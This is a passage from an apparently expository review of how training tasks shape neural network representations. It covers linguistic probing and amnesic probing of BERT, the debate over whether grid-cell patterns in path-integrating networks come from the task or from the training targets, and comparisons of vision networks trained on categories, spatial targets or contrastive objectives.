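A probe tested on unfamiliar verbs needs the vectors for past-tense verbs to share a pattern. GloVe vectors do, because verbs in the same tense tend to appear near similar words. Random vectors have no such pattern until training creates one, and the inference data may contain too few examples of many verbs for that to happen. GloVe also helped with inference, the main task. With random vectors, the simpler encoder scored about 5 points lower and the averaged LSTM about 7 points lower.

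A researcher who probed only the finished network could easily have concluded that it learned its grammar from inference training, when most of that grammar came from the earlier task of fitting word vectors. The network was trained on two tasks, and the probe measured their combined result. The same confound arises on a larger scale in current language models, which go through further training after pretraining.

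When the researchers repeated the control experiment with random word vectors, fixing a property again made little difference. The averaged LSTM scored 63.75% on tense after ordinary training and 63.07% when tense never varied. Both scores are above chance, even though the control network had no pretrained vectors and did not need tense for inference. Other words in the sentence may provide clues, since words such as "yesterday" tend to accompany past-tense verbs and the researchers separated only the words directly associated with each property.

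### A useless letter that keeps changing

In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues replaced sentences with random strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long. They trained a network to detect whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random position after the first letter in some strings, and trained a probe to detect which strings contained it.

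In one version, a random half of the strings contained a c, so the letter was irrelevant to the task. An LSTM encoder with 200 hidden units solved the task perfectly, and a separate classifier could still detect the c with 90.3% accuracy. When the c appeared in all and only the pairs that began with the same letter, so it could have provided the answer, the classifier's accuracy rose to 100%.

This result addresses the weakness of the control datasets, because here the useless property varied throughout training. Still, finding the property in the encoder doesn't show that training put it there, because the researchers compared the probe with chance rather than with an untrained encoder. Zhang and Bowman's results suggest that random recurrent weights alone could preserve a good deal of information about which letters a string contains. Smaller encoders retained less about the c while doing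 equally well on the task, so spare capacity seems to be part of the reason encoders retain it.

The researchers also tried to remove this information by training a second classifier to detect the c while training the encoder to make that classifier fail. With random noise, they found no setting that worked. In one run, the second classifier did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards detected the c perfectly. The encoder had changed how it represented the letter without losing the information. The failure of one probe is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent, especially if the network was trained to make that probe fail.

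### Removing a property from the activations

A property that can be decoded from a network's representation may not affect the network's output, because later layers may not use the directions that represent it. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. Suppose a linear probe finds that a direction w, with length 1, distinguishes nouns from other words. For activations h, the researcher can remove that direction by calculating

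h′ = h − (w · h)w

The new activations have no component along w, so that probe no longer works. A different direction may also distinguish nouns, so the researcher repeats the procedure until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The researcher then passes the altered activations to the output layer and measures how well BERT still predicts words.

Any large change to the activations might harm the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows some of their results for sentences with no hidden words, for which BERT gave the right word about 94% of the time before any directions were removed.

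| Removed property | Probe accuracy before removal | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

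Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's word prediction far more than removing random directions, so BERT appears to use that information. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal, although six is too few to establish a general relationship.

The result for phrase boundaries needs some qualification. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. All these results also come from interventions just before the output. The researchers suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier, and they examined other layers separately.

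A larger problem was that the removal method could delete most of a layer. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, which have 41 labels, the repeated probes removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions. Word prediction fell to 7.1%, but removing the same number of random directions also reduced it to 12.3%.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activations for that label and for all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about a property. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, then accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

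| Method | Part of speech, 12 types | Part of speech, 45 types | Grammatical relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 73.0% / 90.2% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 8.7% / 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 86.9% / 94.1% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 79.5% / 94.0% |
| LEACE | 90.2% / 94.0% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |

With the original method, removing random directions harmed BERT's predictions more than removing the property did in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With the gentler methods, removing the property always harmed predictions, while removing random directions hardly affected them. BERT therefore seems to use part of speech and grammatical relations at this point, but less heavily than the original figures suggested. For the 12 parts of speech, most of the harm was to predictions of function words such as determiners and conjunctions, and predictions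 of verbs did not get worse.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also added the correct labels back to the altered activations and retrained the output layer. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy rose above 96% for all three properties. This suggests that the missing labels, rather than other damage, accounted for most of the lost accuracy. But these methods remove only linear information, so a network with further nonlinear layers might still recover the property.

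*Probing via Prompting* removed attention heads from a language model, rather than directions from its activations, to test whether the model uses linguistic properties. Each attention head selects which earlier words to draw on. For all five properties examined, removing the heads that mattered most for decoding the property increased the model's loss more than removing random heads did. The increase was largest for named entities, which the probe accuracies did not predict. Heads may also carry other information, so this method is less specific than removing a direction.

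### What the interventions leave undecided

Tests of this kind are still uncommon in research on grammar. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles and found good evidence that transformers encode a substantial amount of syntax. But only 19% of the studies intervened in a network, and 30% of the results came from BERT alone, so it is less certain whether current, much larger models use the grammar that probes find in them.

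In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The correct closing bracket depends on which unclosed bracket opened most recently. A probe could decode depth, the number of brackets open at each point, with a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task.

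Removing the directions for depth did not reduce accuracy in those versions. Preventing the network from attending to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4 points. When Sharma and colleagues intervened in the calculation that directs attention, they found that the depth directions took part in it. Depth and related information may therefore have helped the network find the bracket before that information became unnecessary.

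They found a similar reliance on attention in a simple grammatical task. The network had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject, with up to three distracting nouns in between. Four networks with different seeds all scored above 99%. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced three of them to chance, but not the fourth, which must have had another way of getting the answer. An intervention can therefore prove that a network uses a mechanism without proving that the task requires it.

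Probes and interventions can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In middle layers, replacing the activations for an object could change the network's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the same parts of the image, but replacing them had no effect.

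*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports that probes could decode chosen variables almost perfectly from language models with up to 12 billion parameters after only 1,000 training steps. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no reliable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its replication in another family of models gave only weak support by its own criteria. Its earliest measurements come from step 1,000, so they cannot show whether the variables were already decodable before training. The failure of one push also does not show that a model ignores a variable, because the model may use it in another layer or along a direction that the probe did not find.

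## Grid cells when the training target is changed or removed

Zhang and Bowman compared networks that learned different tasks from the same kind of text. Research on navigation offers a narrower comparison, in which every network learns to track a position and only the format of its answer changes. That format largely determined whether the networks developed units resembling *grid cells*, a type of neuron discovered in 2005.

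A grid cell fires when the animal reaches any point of a regular triangular lattice covering the floor. Researchers also call the pattern hexagonal, because each point has six equally distant neighbours. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* reports that the hippocampus contains *place cells*, which typically fire at only one or two locations in a small enclosure. Grid cells form groups called modules. The cells in a module share one lattice, shifted by a different amount for each cell. An animal has a handful of modules with different spacings.

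Many neuroscientists think that grid cells support *path integration*, in which an animal estimates its position by adding up its own movements. Animals depend on it most when they can't see landmarks. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* notes that damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration.

### The claim that grids come from the task

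In a typical experiment, a recurrent network receives a starting position and then a series of velocities, and must output its position after each step. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to output x and y coordinates and found units with grid-like and band-like activity, though the grids were often square. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, used simulated place cells as targets and wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

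In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) argued that the hexagonal patterns in the second result were indistinguishable from smoothed random noise. They obtained much clearer hexagons with a different kind of simulated place cell and with hidden activities that, like the firing rates of real neurons, could not fall below zero. In a longer version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), they again attributed the grids to path integration with non-negative firing.

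If a network that only has to track its position develops the brain's peculiar lattice, the lattice looks like a task demand. That would also help explain why evolution arrived at it. But a training task includes its targets, and there are many ways to write down a position. The target can be a pair of coordinates, or it can be the activities of a whole population of simulated place cells, each with its own preferred location. In the simplest version, a place cell's activity depends on the animal's distance d from that location as a Gaussian bump:

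exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Sorscher and colleagues instead used a difference of two bumps, a narrow one minus a wide one:

a exp(−d² / 2σ²) − b exp(−d² / 2τ²), with τ greater than σ

A place cell modeled as a difference of two Gaussian bumps is active near its preferred location, falls below zero in a ring around it, and returns to zero farther away. Real place cells have no such ring. Coordinates, Gaussian bumps and differences of bumps all specify the same position, so a network that learns to output any of them has learned to path integrate.

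### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often path integration produces grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena with sides of 2.2 metres, varying the architecture, optimiser, target and many smaller settings. They counted a network as successful at path integration if its average error was below 10 centimetres.

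To look for grids, they mapped each hidden unit's average activity across the arena and computed its grid score, which is high when the map looks similar after a 60-degree rotation. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8. This standard was lenient, because some units with a triangular outline but no repeating lattice also passed.

Most of the networks learned to path integrate, but few had even one such unit. An exact percentage would not mean much, since it would depend on how many networks the researchers trained with each setting. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have made grids more common. The differences between targets are more informative:

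| Training target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Cartesian or polar coordinates | None |
| Gaussian place cells | Almost never |
| Difference of Gaussians, both bumps equally high | None |
| Difference of Gaussians, heights varied | Rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes, one width | Often, depending on the width and seed |
| Difference of softmaxes, several widths and several preferred locations per cell | None |

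The *difference of softmaxes* resembles a difference of Gaussians, but it scales the narrow and wide bumps so that each kind adds up to 1 across the place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues found it in the code for the earlier experiments, although the papers described an ordinary difference of Gaussians with equal heights. When they used the target as the papers described it, no grids appeared. They then tried 1,086 runs with other bump heights, close to those the softmaxes create. One run had better grid scores than the softmax networks, but two runs with the same settings and different seeds scored poorly.

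The bottom row of the table describes a more realistic target. Real place cells vary in the size of their firing fields, and many have more than one field. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells the same variety, the networks estimated position as accurately as before but developed no grids. When grids did appear, nearly every network had only one module, and its spacing increased with the width the researchers had chosen for the target bumps.

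### How the target selects a hexagonal pattern

The theory from Sorscher and colleagues explains why the shape of the bumps matters so much. It simplifies the network to a set of hidden activities from which a linear output layer has to reproduce the target. Let r(x) be the activity of one hidden unit at position x. As training proceeds, r changes approximately as

dr/dt = −λr + Σr

Here λ is a penalty on large activities, and Σ is a table of how similar the target is at each pair of positions. If identical place cells cover the floor evenly, the entries of Σ depend only on the displacement between the positions. Multiplying a wave by such a table changes only the wave's strength. Each wave therefore grows at a rate equal to the target's power at that wave's frequency, minus λ.

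For an unlimited floor, the formulas for the bumps give the power. In the table below, the wide bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, and the power of the Gaussian target at frequency zero is set to 1. Frequencies are in radians per bump width σ.

| Frequency | Gaussian | Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | Difference of Gaussians, equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 2.38 | 0.08 |
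| 1 | 0.37 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A wave of frequency zero is constant activity across the floor. It grows fastest for the Gaussian target, so no repeating pattern takes over. It also grows fastest when the target is the difference between two bumps of equal height, because the wide bump covers four times the area of the narrow one and outweighs it. When the bumps have equal totals, they cancel at frequency zero, and the power peaks at a frequency of about 0.96. Softmaxes make the totals equal, which is why this detail of the code was so important.

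The peak determines the wavelength but not the direction, so waves of that length grow equally fast whichever way they run across the floor. A hidden unit could combine them into stripes, squares or irregular blobs. Requiring activities to be non-negative helps narrow down these patterns. Every wave falls below zero somewhere, so the unit needs some constant activity to raise the whole pattern. That constant carries no information about where the animal is, so an efficient code uses as little of it as possible.

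| Pattern | Waves of height 1 | Highest value | Lowest value | Constant needed, relative to the pattern's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | One | 1 | −1 | 1.41 |
| Square lattice | Two, at right angles | 2 | −2 | 2.00 |
| Hexagonal lattice | Three, 60 degrees apart | 3 | −1.5 | 1.22 |

The hexagonal pattern needs the smallest constant because its three waves can all peak at the same point but can never all reach their troughs together. In their review of grid cell theories, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) attribute this efficiency argument to Dordek and colleagues. Sorscher and colleagues reach the same pattern with a different calculation, where non-negativity makes waves interact in threes and favors sets whose directions cancel out.

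With bumps 12 centimetres wide, the calculation gives a hexagonal lattice with a spacing of about 90 centimetres, and doubling their width doubles the spacing. The calculation doesn't involve velocity or memory. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, point out that Sorscher and colleagues had themselves obtained grids from shallow networks that received no velocities and only reproduced the place-cell target. Path integration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for grids to develop in trained networks.

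### The reply and the rebuttals

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these results agreed with their theory, because hexagonal grids emerge robustly "precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and fail to appear when it predicts they should not. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, since networks that don't meet its conditions for grids don't refute it. But those conditions concern the training target, so the reply is a weaker defence of the claim that path integration produces grids.

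The two groups also disagreed about whether the conditions were accurate. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction*, Schaeffer and colleagues reported several results that the theory does not explain well:

- Difference-of-Gaussians targets with a suitable peak frequency still produced grids only occasionally.
- Making hidden activities non-negative increased the scores for square lattices even more than those for hexagonal ones, although the theory says that it should favour hexagons.
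- Sorscher and colleagues had shown that grids survived changes in the softmax target's width, but only between 11 and 13 centimetres. Over a range of 8 to 20 centimetres, grids came and went, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

They also disputed whether Gaussian targets could produce grid cells. The Sorscher group had released code that produced square lattices from Gaussian place cells, using a more complex architecture that randomly switched off half of the relevant units at each training step. The lattices disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced this dropout or changed the learning rate or optimiser, although path integration remained accurate. In the simpler architecture, they tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 centimetres and found no more lattice structure than in smoothed random noise.

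This noise comparison serves much the same purpose as an untrained baseline. Smooth random activity has bumps, and in a small arena a few bumps sometimes line up well enough to produce a high grid score. Without the comparison, some of these chance patterns would count as grid cells.

Independent experiments also support the critics' view of Gaussian targets. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (Xu and colleagues, 2022) obtained hexagonal patterns by adding a loss term that rewards a network for keeping nearby distances in proportion. Without that term, Gaussian targets produced no lattices. *Hexagons all the way down*, a later study of such distance-preserving codes, likewise describes the link between grids and path integration in the early models as weak.

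A close match to the brain hadn't settled the question either. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues used linear regression to predict recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex, and path-integrating networks did almost as well as recordings from other mice. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the networks scored well because their activities varied in many independent directions, which gave the regression more to work with. They measured this with the participation ratio

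(λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> + …)² / (λ<sub>1</sub>² + λ<sub>2</sub>² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 10 if the activities vary equally in ten directions and 1 if they vary in only one. Across several types of network, a higher ratio went with a better published match to the mouse data. They acknowledge that a correlation of this kind is not strong evidence, though other groups found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in humans.

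In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks. This conclusion seems likely for any explanation that depends on rings of negative activity around place cells. The experiments show that path integration is not sufficient to produce grid cells, but it could still be one of several requirements.

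### Removing one requirement at a time

Dorrell and Whittington defend that view, arguing that grid cells are the best solution when a code for position must allow path integration, let a nonlinear decoder distinguish many positions, and respect biological limits such as non-negative firing. To show what each requirement contributes, they computed the best codes directly instead of training networks to imitate place cells.

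They express path integration as a condition on the code g(x), the list of activities at position x. For each movement Δx there must be one matrix W(Δx) that updates the code correctly wherever the animal starts:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

Waves satisfy this condition. In one dimension, if two units have activities cos(kx) and sin(kx), a step of Δx rotates this pair by the angle kΔx for any starting x, so the same matrix describes the step at every position. Under this condition, the whole code must consist of a small number of such waves.

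The condition also helps explain modules. If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is the one whose lattice lies one step farther north. This is true at every point of the lattice. If each cell instead had several irregularly placed fields, the same step could activate different cells depending on where the animal was, so the network would have to learn separate updates for different places.

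The decoder affects the number of modules. N cells that are either on or off can distinguish up to 2<sup>N</sup> positions if each position has a different combination of active cells, but at most N if each position has its own cell. A linear decoder can't take full advantage of combinations, because detecting one means responding only when several cells are active together.

Dorrell and Whittington represent nonlinear decoding with a penalty on positions whose codes are close. For two codes a distance D apart, the penalty is proportional to exp(−D²/2σ²), where σ here sets how far apart two codes must be to count as distinct. If σ is 1, moving two identical codes a distance of 1 apart reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.61, but moving codes from 3 to 4 apart reduces it only from 0.011 to 0.0003. The best code therefore mainly separates positions that are hard to tell apart, whereas their linear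 objective still rewards further separation of positions that are already distinct.

With few cells and non-negative activities, the best codes were:

| Decoding objective | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

When there were more cells than positions to distinguish, place cells were best in all four cases. For lattices to be best, there must therefore also be too few cells to give every position its own.

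Non-negativity instead ties the lattice pattern to individual cells. Rotating a good code preserves its distances and path integration, but it turns individual units into mixtures that may have no recognisable lattice. Most rotations would make some activities negative, so requiring non-negative activities rules them out. The hidden layers that Braun and colleagues studied have a similar freedom to rotate. This freedom is also why Schaeffer and colleagues think that a task may predict what a population of neurons represents but will rarely predict the tuning of single neurons without further constraints.

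In the earlier models, grids derived from difference-of-Gaussians targets without path integration fall into two groups, with lattices rotated 30 degrees from each other. Real modules don't show this pattern. When a recurrent network also has to path integrate, its lattices align. So the task affected the lattices' relative orientation, even though the target produced the hexagons.

But path integration in these networks doesn't seem to depend on the grid units. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies in which standard recurrent networks tracked movement using units whose activity forms stripes, and could do so without their grid units. Chu and colleagues explain this by showing that the networks split movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems. The networks then combine the stripes into a lattice because the loss rewards the lattice's frequency, not because tracking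 position requires it.

The three-part explanation is persuasive, but it is less independent of its authors' own work than a review might suggest. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models whose best solution has several properly aligned modules. One is their own earlier work. The other, from Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, has no place-cell targets, but it uses Dorrell and Whittington's nonlinear objective and adds several other terms. Neither model reproduces the cells that respond to both position on a lattice and direction of travel, which appear to update the brain's estimate of position.

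All three *eLife* reviewers of Dorrell and Whittington's paper thought it overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration, and the two agreed to moderate the claim. One reviewer also noted that the grids in a real module differ slightly but consistently in spacing and orientation, whereas the theory's lattices are exact shifted copies of one another.

### Predicting the next observation

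Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, removed both coordinates and place cells from the training targets. Their network moves around a simulated arena and at each step receives its speed, how far it has turned, and a noisy, partly hidden sensory observation. The training is self-supervised because the network learns to predict the next complete observation.

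Half of the network's 2,048 units receive sensory and motion signals, and the other half receive signals only from other units. Each unit's outgoing weights are either all positive (excitatory) or all negative (inhibitory), a restriction neuroscientists call Dale's law. After training, 58 units, most of them without direct input, passed a grid-score threshold of 0.3, and 307 units behaved like place cells.

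The researchers then changed one component at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Dale's law removed | Grid-like units without direct input fell from 58 to 3 |
| Each unit allowed to learn a constant offset | No grid-like units; place-like units remained |
| Movement given relative to the room, not the animal | Both kinds still appeared |
| No movement signals | Both kinds still appeared |

The last result is compatible with the view that grid cells need path integration. Although the network no longer receives velocities, it can work out its movement from successive observations, because these change smoothly along the animal's route. To predict the next observation, it must then update some estimate of where it is, so the task still imposes much of the same demand.

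The first two changes show that the architecture matters as much as the objective. All of these networks were trained to predict observations, but hardly any lattices formed when inhibition was unconstrained or when learned offsets could take over part of inhibition's role. A researcher who trained only the unconstrained version would find place cells and conclude that prediction doesn't lead to grids.

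It is less certain how reliably the grids emerge. Across ten seeds, the network had an average of 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19, and 299 place-like units, with a standard deviation of 5. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the variation comes from the grid score. In the main network, lowering the grid-score threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 increased the count to 542, including units with distorted lattices near the walls. They used the lower threshold when they tested 1,000 combinations of settings. A comparison with smoothed noise would be particularly useful at that threshold, because noise had often matched trained networks in the earlier dispute.

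The data also retained spatial structure without the position targets, because the researchers generated observations so that nearby places look alike, which gives the network information about distance. This is not enough to produce lattices, as the failed versions show. But the smoothness of the observations might affect the spacing of the grid, as the width of the place cells did in supervised networks. Training on observations that change more quickly or slowly across the arena would test this. Like most of its predecessors, the model produced only one module.

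### Looking for the pattern in the target

In the supervised grid-cell experiments, a probe on the inputs would have found no lattice, since the inputs were only velocities. Any search for the lattice's source needed to examine the training targets. Dordek and colleagues had already done such an analysis in 2016. They applied a non-negative form of principal component analysis to difference-of-Gaussians place cells and obtained hexagonal patterns without training any network to navigate.

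The pattern was easy to miss because each target cell is a round bump with a ring, which does not look hexagonal. The preferred wavelength is visible only in the correlations across the whole population, and it produces a hexagonal lattice only when activities cannot be negative. A researcher could therefore build the structure into a target without intending to.

One of the *eLife* reviewers objected that some modellers had looked for the function of grid cells and for settings that produce them at the same time, which makes success almost inevitable. Dorrell and Whittington replied that every theory of this kind has parameters, and that a theory that works only for particular values may be true only for those values. Their reply is fair if the values can be checked against the brain. But when researchers choose a training target because it produces lattices, the lattices are no longer evidence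 that the task requires them.

A network that receives only a starting point and velocities must represent its position to answer correctly, whether it answers in coordinates or in place cells. All of these networks share this demand, so a probe for position should succeed in each of them. The hexagonal lattice, however, appeared reliably with only one answer format.

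## Vision networks trained on categories, on positions, without labels or not at all

Path-integrating networks are all trained to output a position, and researchers have mostly varied the format of that output. They have made larger changes with image networks, training them to output an object's position instead of its name, removing the labels, assigning labels at random, and analysing untrained networks. Each change reduces what the labels could have contributed. Any structure that remains must come from the images, the architecture, the analyst's method, or some part of training that doesn't depend on labels.

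### Positions instead of names

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, trained ResNets on the same images with different targets. They used a 3D graphics engine to render 1.3 million images, each with one object in a random position and pose against a random background. The objects came from 548 digital models in 117 categories. Because the engine placed every object, they knew its exact distance from the camera, its horizontal and vertical position (which they call translation) and its rotation. They trained some networks to estimate one or more of these, and others to identify the object's category or specific model.

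They then compared networks using CKA on 2,000 new images, at four depths in an 18-layer ResNet. In the early and middle layers, networks trained on different targets were often as similar as networks trained on the same target from different seeds. Clear differences appeared only at the deepest of the four depths, about 15 layers in. Networks trained on rotation differed most from the rest.

The geometry of the images connects targets that sound unrelated. The researchers measured translation in three-dimensional space, not in pixels. An object that appears halfway to the edge of the picture could be one metre to the side and two metres away, or three metres to the side and six metres away, so a network has to judge distance to report translation. Rotation is measured from a standard orientation for each object, so, as Xie and colleagues point out, a network has to recognise the object to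 report its rotation. Judging distance, in turn, depends on rotation. The researchers scaled all objects to the same length, so apparent size is a good clue to distance, but an object pointing at the camera looks shorter than one seen from the side. All the networks also had to separate the object from the background.

Xie and colleagues suggest a further cause, that the images varied in every property, including those a network didn't have to report. To test this, they compared networks trained on images from a single category with networks trained on all 117, fitting probes for category on test images from all the categories. Networks that had learned to estimate distance, translation or rotation encoded category better in their intermediate layers if category had varied during training. The results were similar for position, which they held constant by always pointing the camera at the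 object's centre. However, when position varied during the training of networks that named categories, their intermediate layers encoded it better but their last two layers encoded it less well.

This seems to contradict Hermann and Lampinen, who found that training suppressed features the task didn't need. The results differ partly because Hermann and Lampinen compared trained networks with untrained ones, while this experiment compared networks trained on more and less varied images. A network trained on only one kind of object may have poor filters for the other 116, so its low score doesn't show that the other networks learned categories as such. But the baseline can't explain the whole difference, because Xie and colleagues also found that networks trained on spatial targets usually encoded category much better than untrained networks did. This may be because an object's shape helps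 determine both its category and how its outline changes with distance and rotation.

The researchers also measured how well a regression from each network's activations predicted recordings from four areas of the primate visual cortex. The table gives average scores for a 50-layer ResNet, where 1 is the best possible, and scores for agreement with how primates categorise objects.

| Training target | Number of outputs | Match to brain recordings | Match to behaviour |
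|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 0.238 | 0.020 |
| Distance | 1 | 0.399 | 0.107 |
| Translation | 2 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.403 | 0.171 |
| Category | 117 | 0.412 | 0.440 |
| All spatial and category targets | 674 | 0.411 | 0.413 |

Training a network to report a single number, the distance, improved its predictions of these recordings over random weights by about 93% as much as training it on 117 categories. Training clearly mattered, but the choice of task made little difference. Neuroscientists have often inferred that this part of the brain evolved or developed to recognise objects because category-trained networks match its recordings well. The results in the table weaken that inference considerably.

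The two score columns differ so much partly because they use different layers. The brain score uses the layer that best predicts the recordings from each brain area, and most of these layers came before the point where the networks diverged. The behavioural score uses the next-to-last layer, where the differences between tasks are large. It also measures categorisation, which favours networks trained on categories. Agreement with the brain was less uniform on other recordings. In five further tests on the inferior temporal cortex, networks trained on spatial targets did significantly worse than category-trained ones on two and better on one.

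### Navigating to different objects

In *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move through detailed scans of real rooms until they had a good view of a named object, such as a fridge. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network receives rewards for its actions instead of correct answers. They randomly split the objects in a room into two halves, trained some networks to find objects from one half and some to find objects from the other, and compared the part of each network that processes the camera images.

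Their measure finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose activations correlate as strongly as possible. It then averages these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the activity, and subtracts the average from 1 to give a distance. Networks trained to find different objects were no further apart than networks trained from different seeds to find the same objects. Wijmans and colleagues found the same pattern in four other environments and with a second architecture.

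They also tested whether the representations were useful for the other task. They froze the visual part of a network trained on one half of the objects and trained a new controller to find the other half. This took less experience than training a whole network from scratch. In another experiment, the robots had to reach a given point in one of six versions of an apartment, each with the furniture arranged differently. Networks trained in three of the versions had much the same visual representations as networks trained in the other three.

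Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were quite similar. A robot looking for a fridge and one looking for a chair both have to avoid walls, recognise where they are and notice objects along the way. Dividing the objects at random also tends to put similar ones in both halves. The tasks may also require little from the visual layers. The researchers put about 80% of the adjustable weights in the visual part because a network with a larger controller could do the task with random visual layers. Some of the benefit from the frozen layers might therefore come from their architecture. Testing frozen random layers of the same size would show how much.

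Training on the same images with the same encoder does not always produce such similar results. Mukherjee and Rogers (2020), in *How Does Task Structure Shape Representations in Deep Neural Networks?*, used the same encoder architecture in two models and trained one to reproduce an image and the other to sketch it as a sequence. Shape, location and category were all easier to decode from the sketching model. Both tasks required conveying what was in the image, so this result is closer to the grid-cell experiments, where the format of the answer had a large effect.

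### Three steps of training without labels

In *contrastive training*, one of the self-supervised methods that *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) reviews, the target is which images belong together:

1. Make two altered versions, or views, of every photograph in a batch, for example by cropping it and changing its colours.
2. Pass all the views through the network to get a list of numbers for each.
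3. Adjust the weights so that each view's numbers are more similar to those of its partner than to those of views from other photographs.

SimCLR, the method in the comparison below, turns the third step into a loss. For a view i with partner j, the loss is

−log [ exp(s<sub>ij</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>k≠i</sub> exp(s<sub>ik</sub>/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between two views, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The sum covers every other view in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Suppose a batch contains two photographs, so that each view has one partner and two views from the other photograph, and τ is 0.5. If a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the others, the loss is about 0.34. If the network gives every view the same numbers, the loss rises to 1.10, so the network can't succeed by ignoring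 the images. If it represents colour so strongly that recolouring a photograph lowers the partner's similarity to 0.5, the loss is 0.64. The network therefore does better by encoding whatever distinguishes photographs and survives the alterations. The researcher's choice of alterations determines which properties the network should ignore, much as labels would. Xie and colleagues note that random cropping and resizing may destroy spatial information about objects of the kind their own networks had to report.

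Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, compared SimCLR with ordinary classification. They trained three ResNet-50 networks with each method, all on the same small photographs in ten categories. Each block of a ResNet computes a change and adds it to the activations it received. They compared these changes as well as the running totals after each block.

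| Part of the network | Changes inside the blocks | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| First layers | Similar | Similar |
| Intermediate layers | Much less similar | Similar |
| Last group of blocks | Dissimilar | Rapidly diverging |

In the intermediate layers, networks trained with and without labels reached similar representations by different steps. The activations inside the blocks differed so much that a researcher who recorded only those would have concluded that removing the labels changed the network a great deal.

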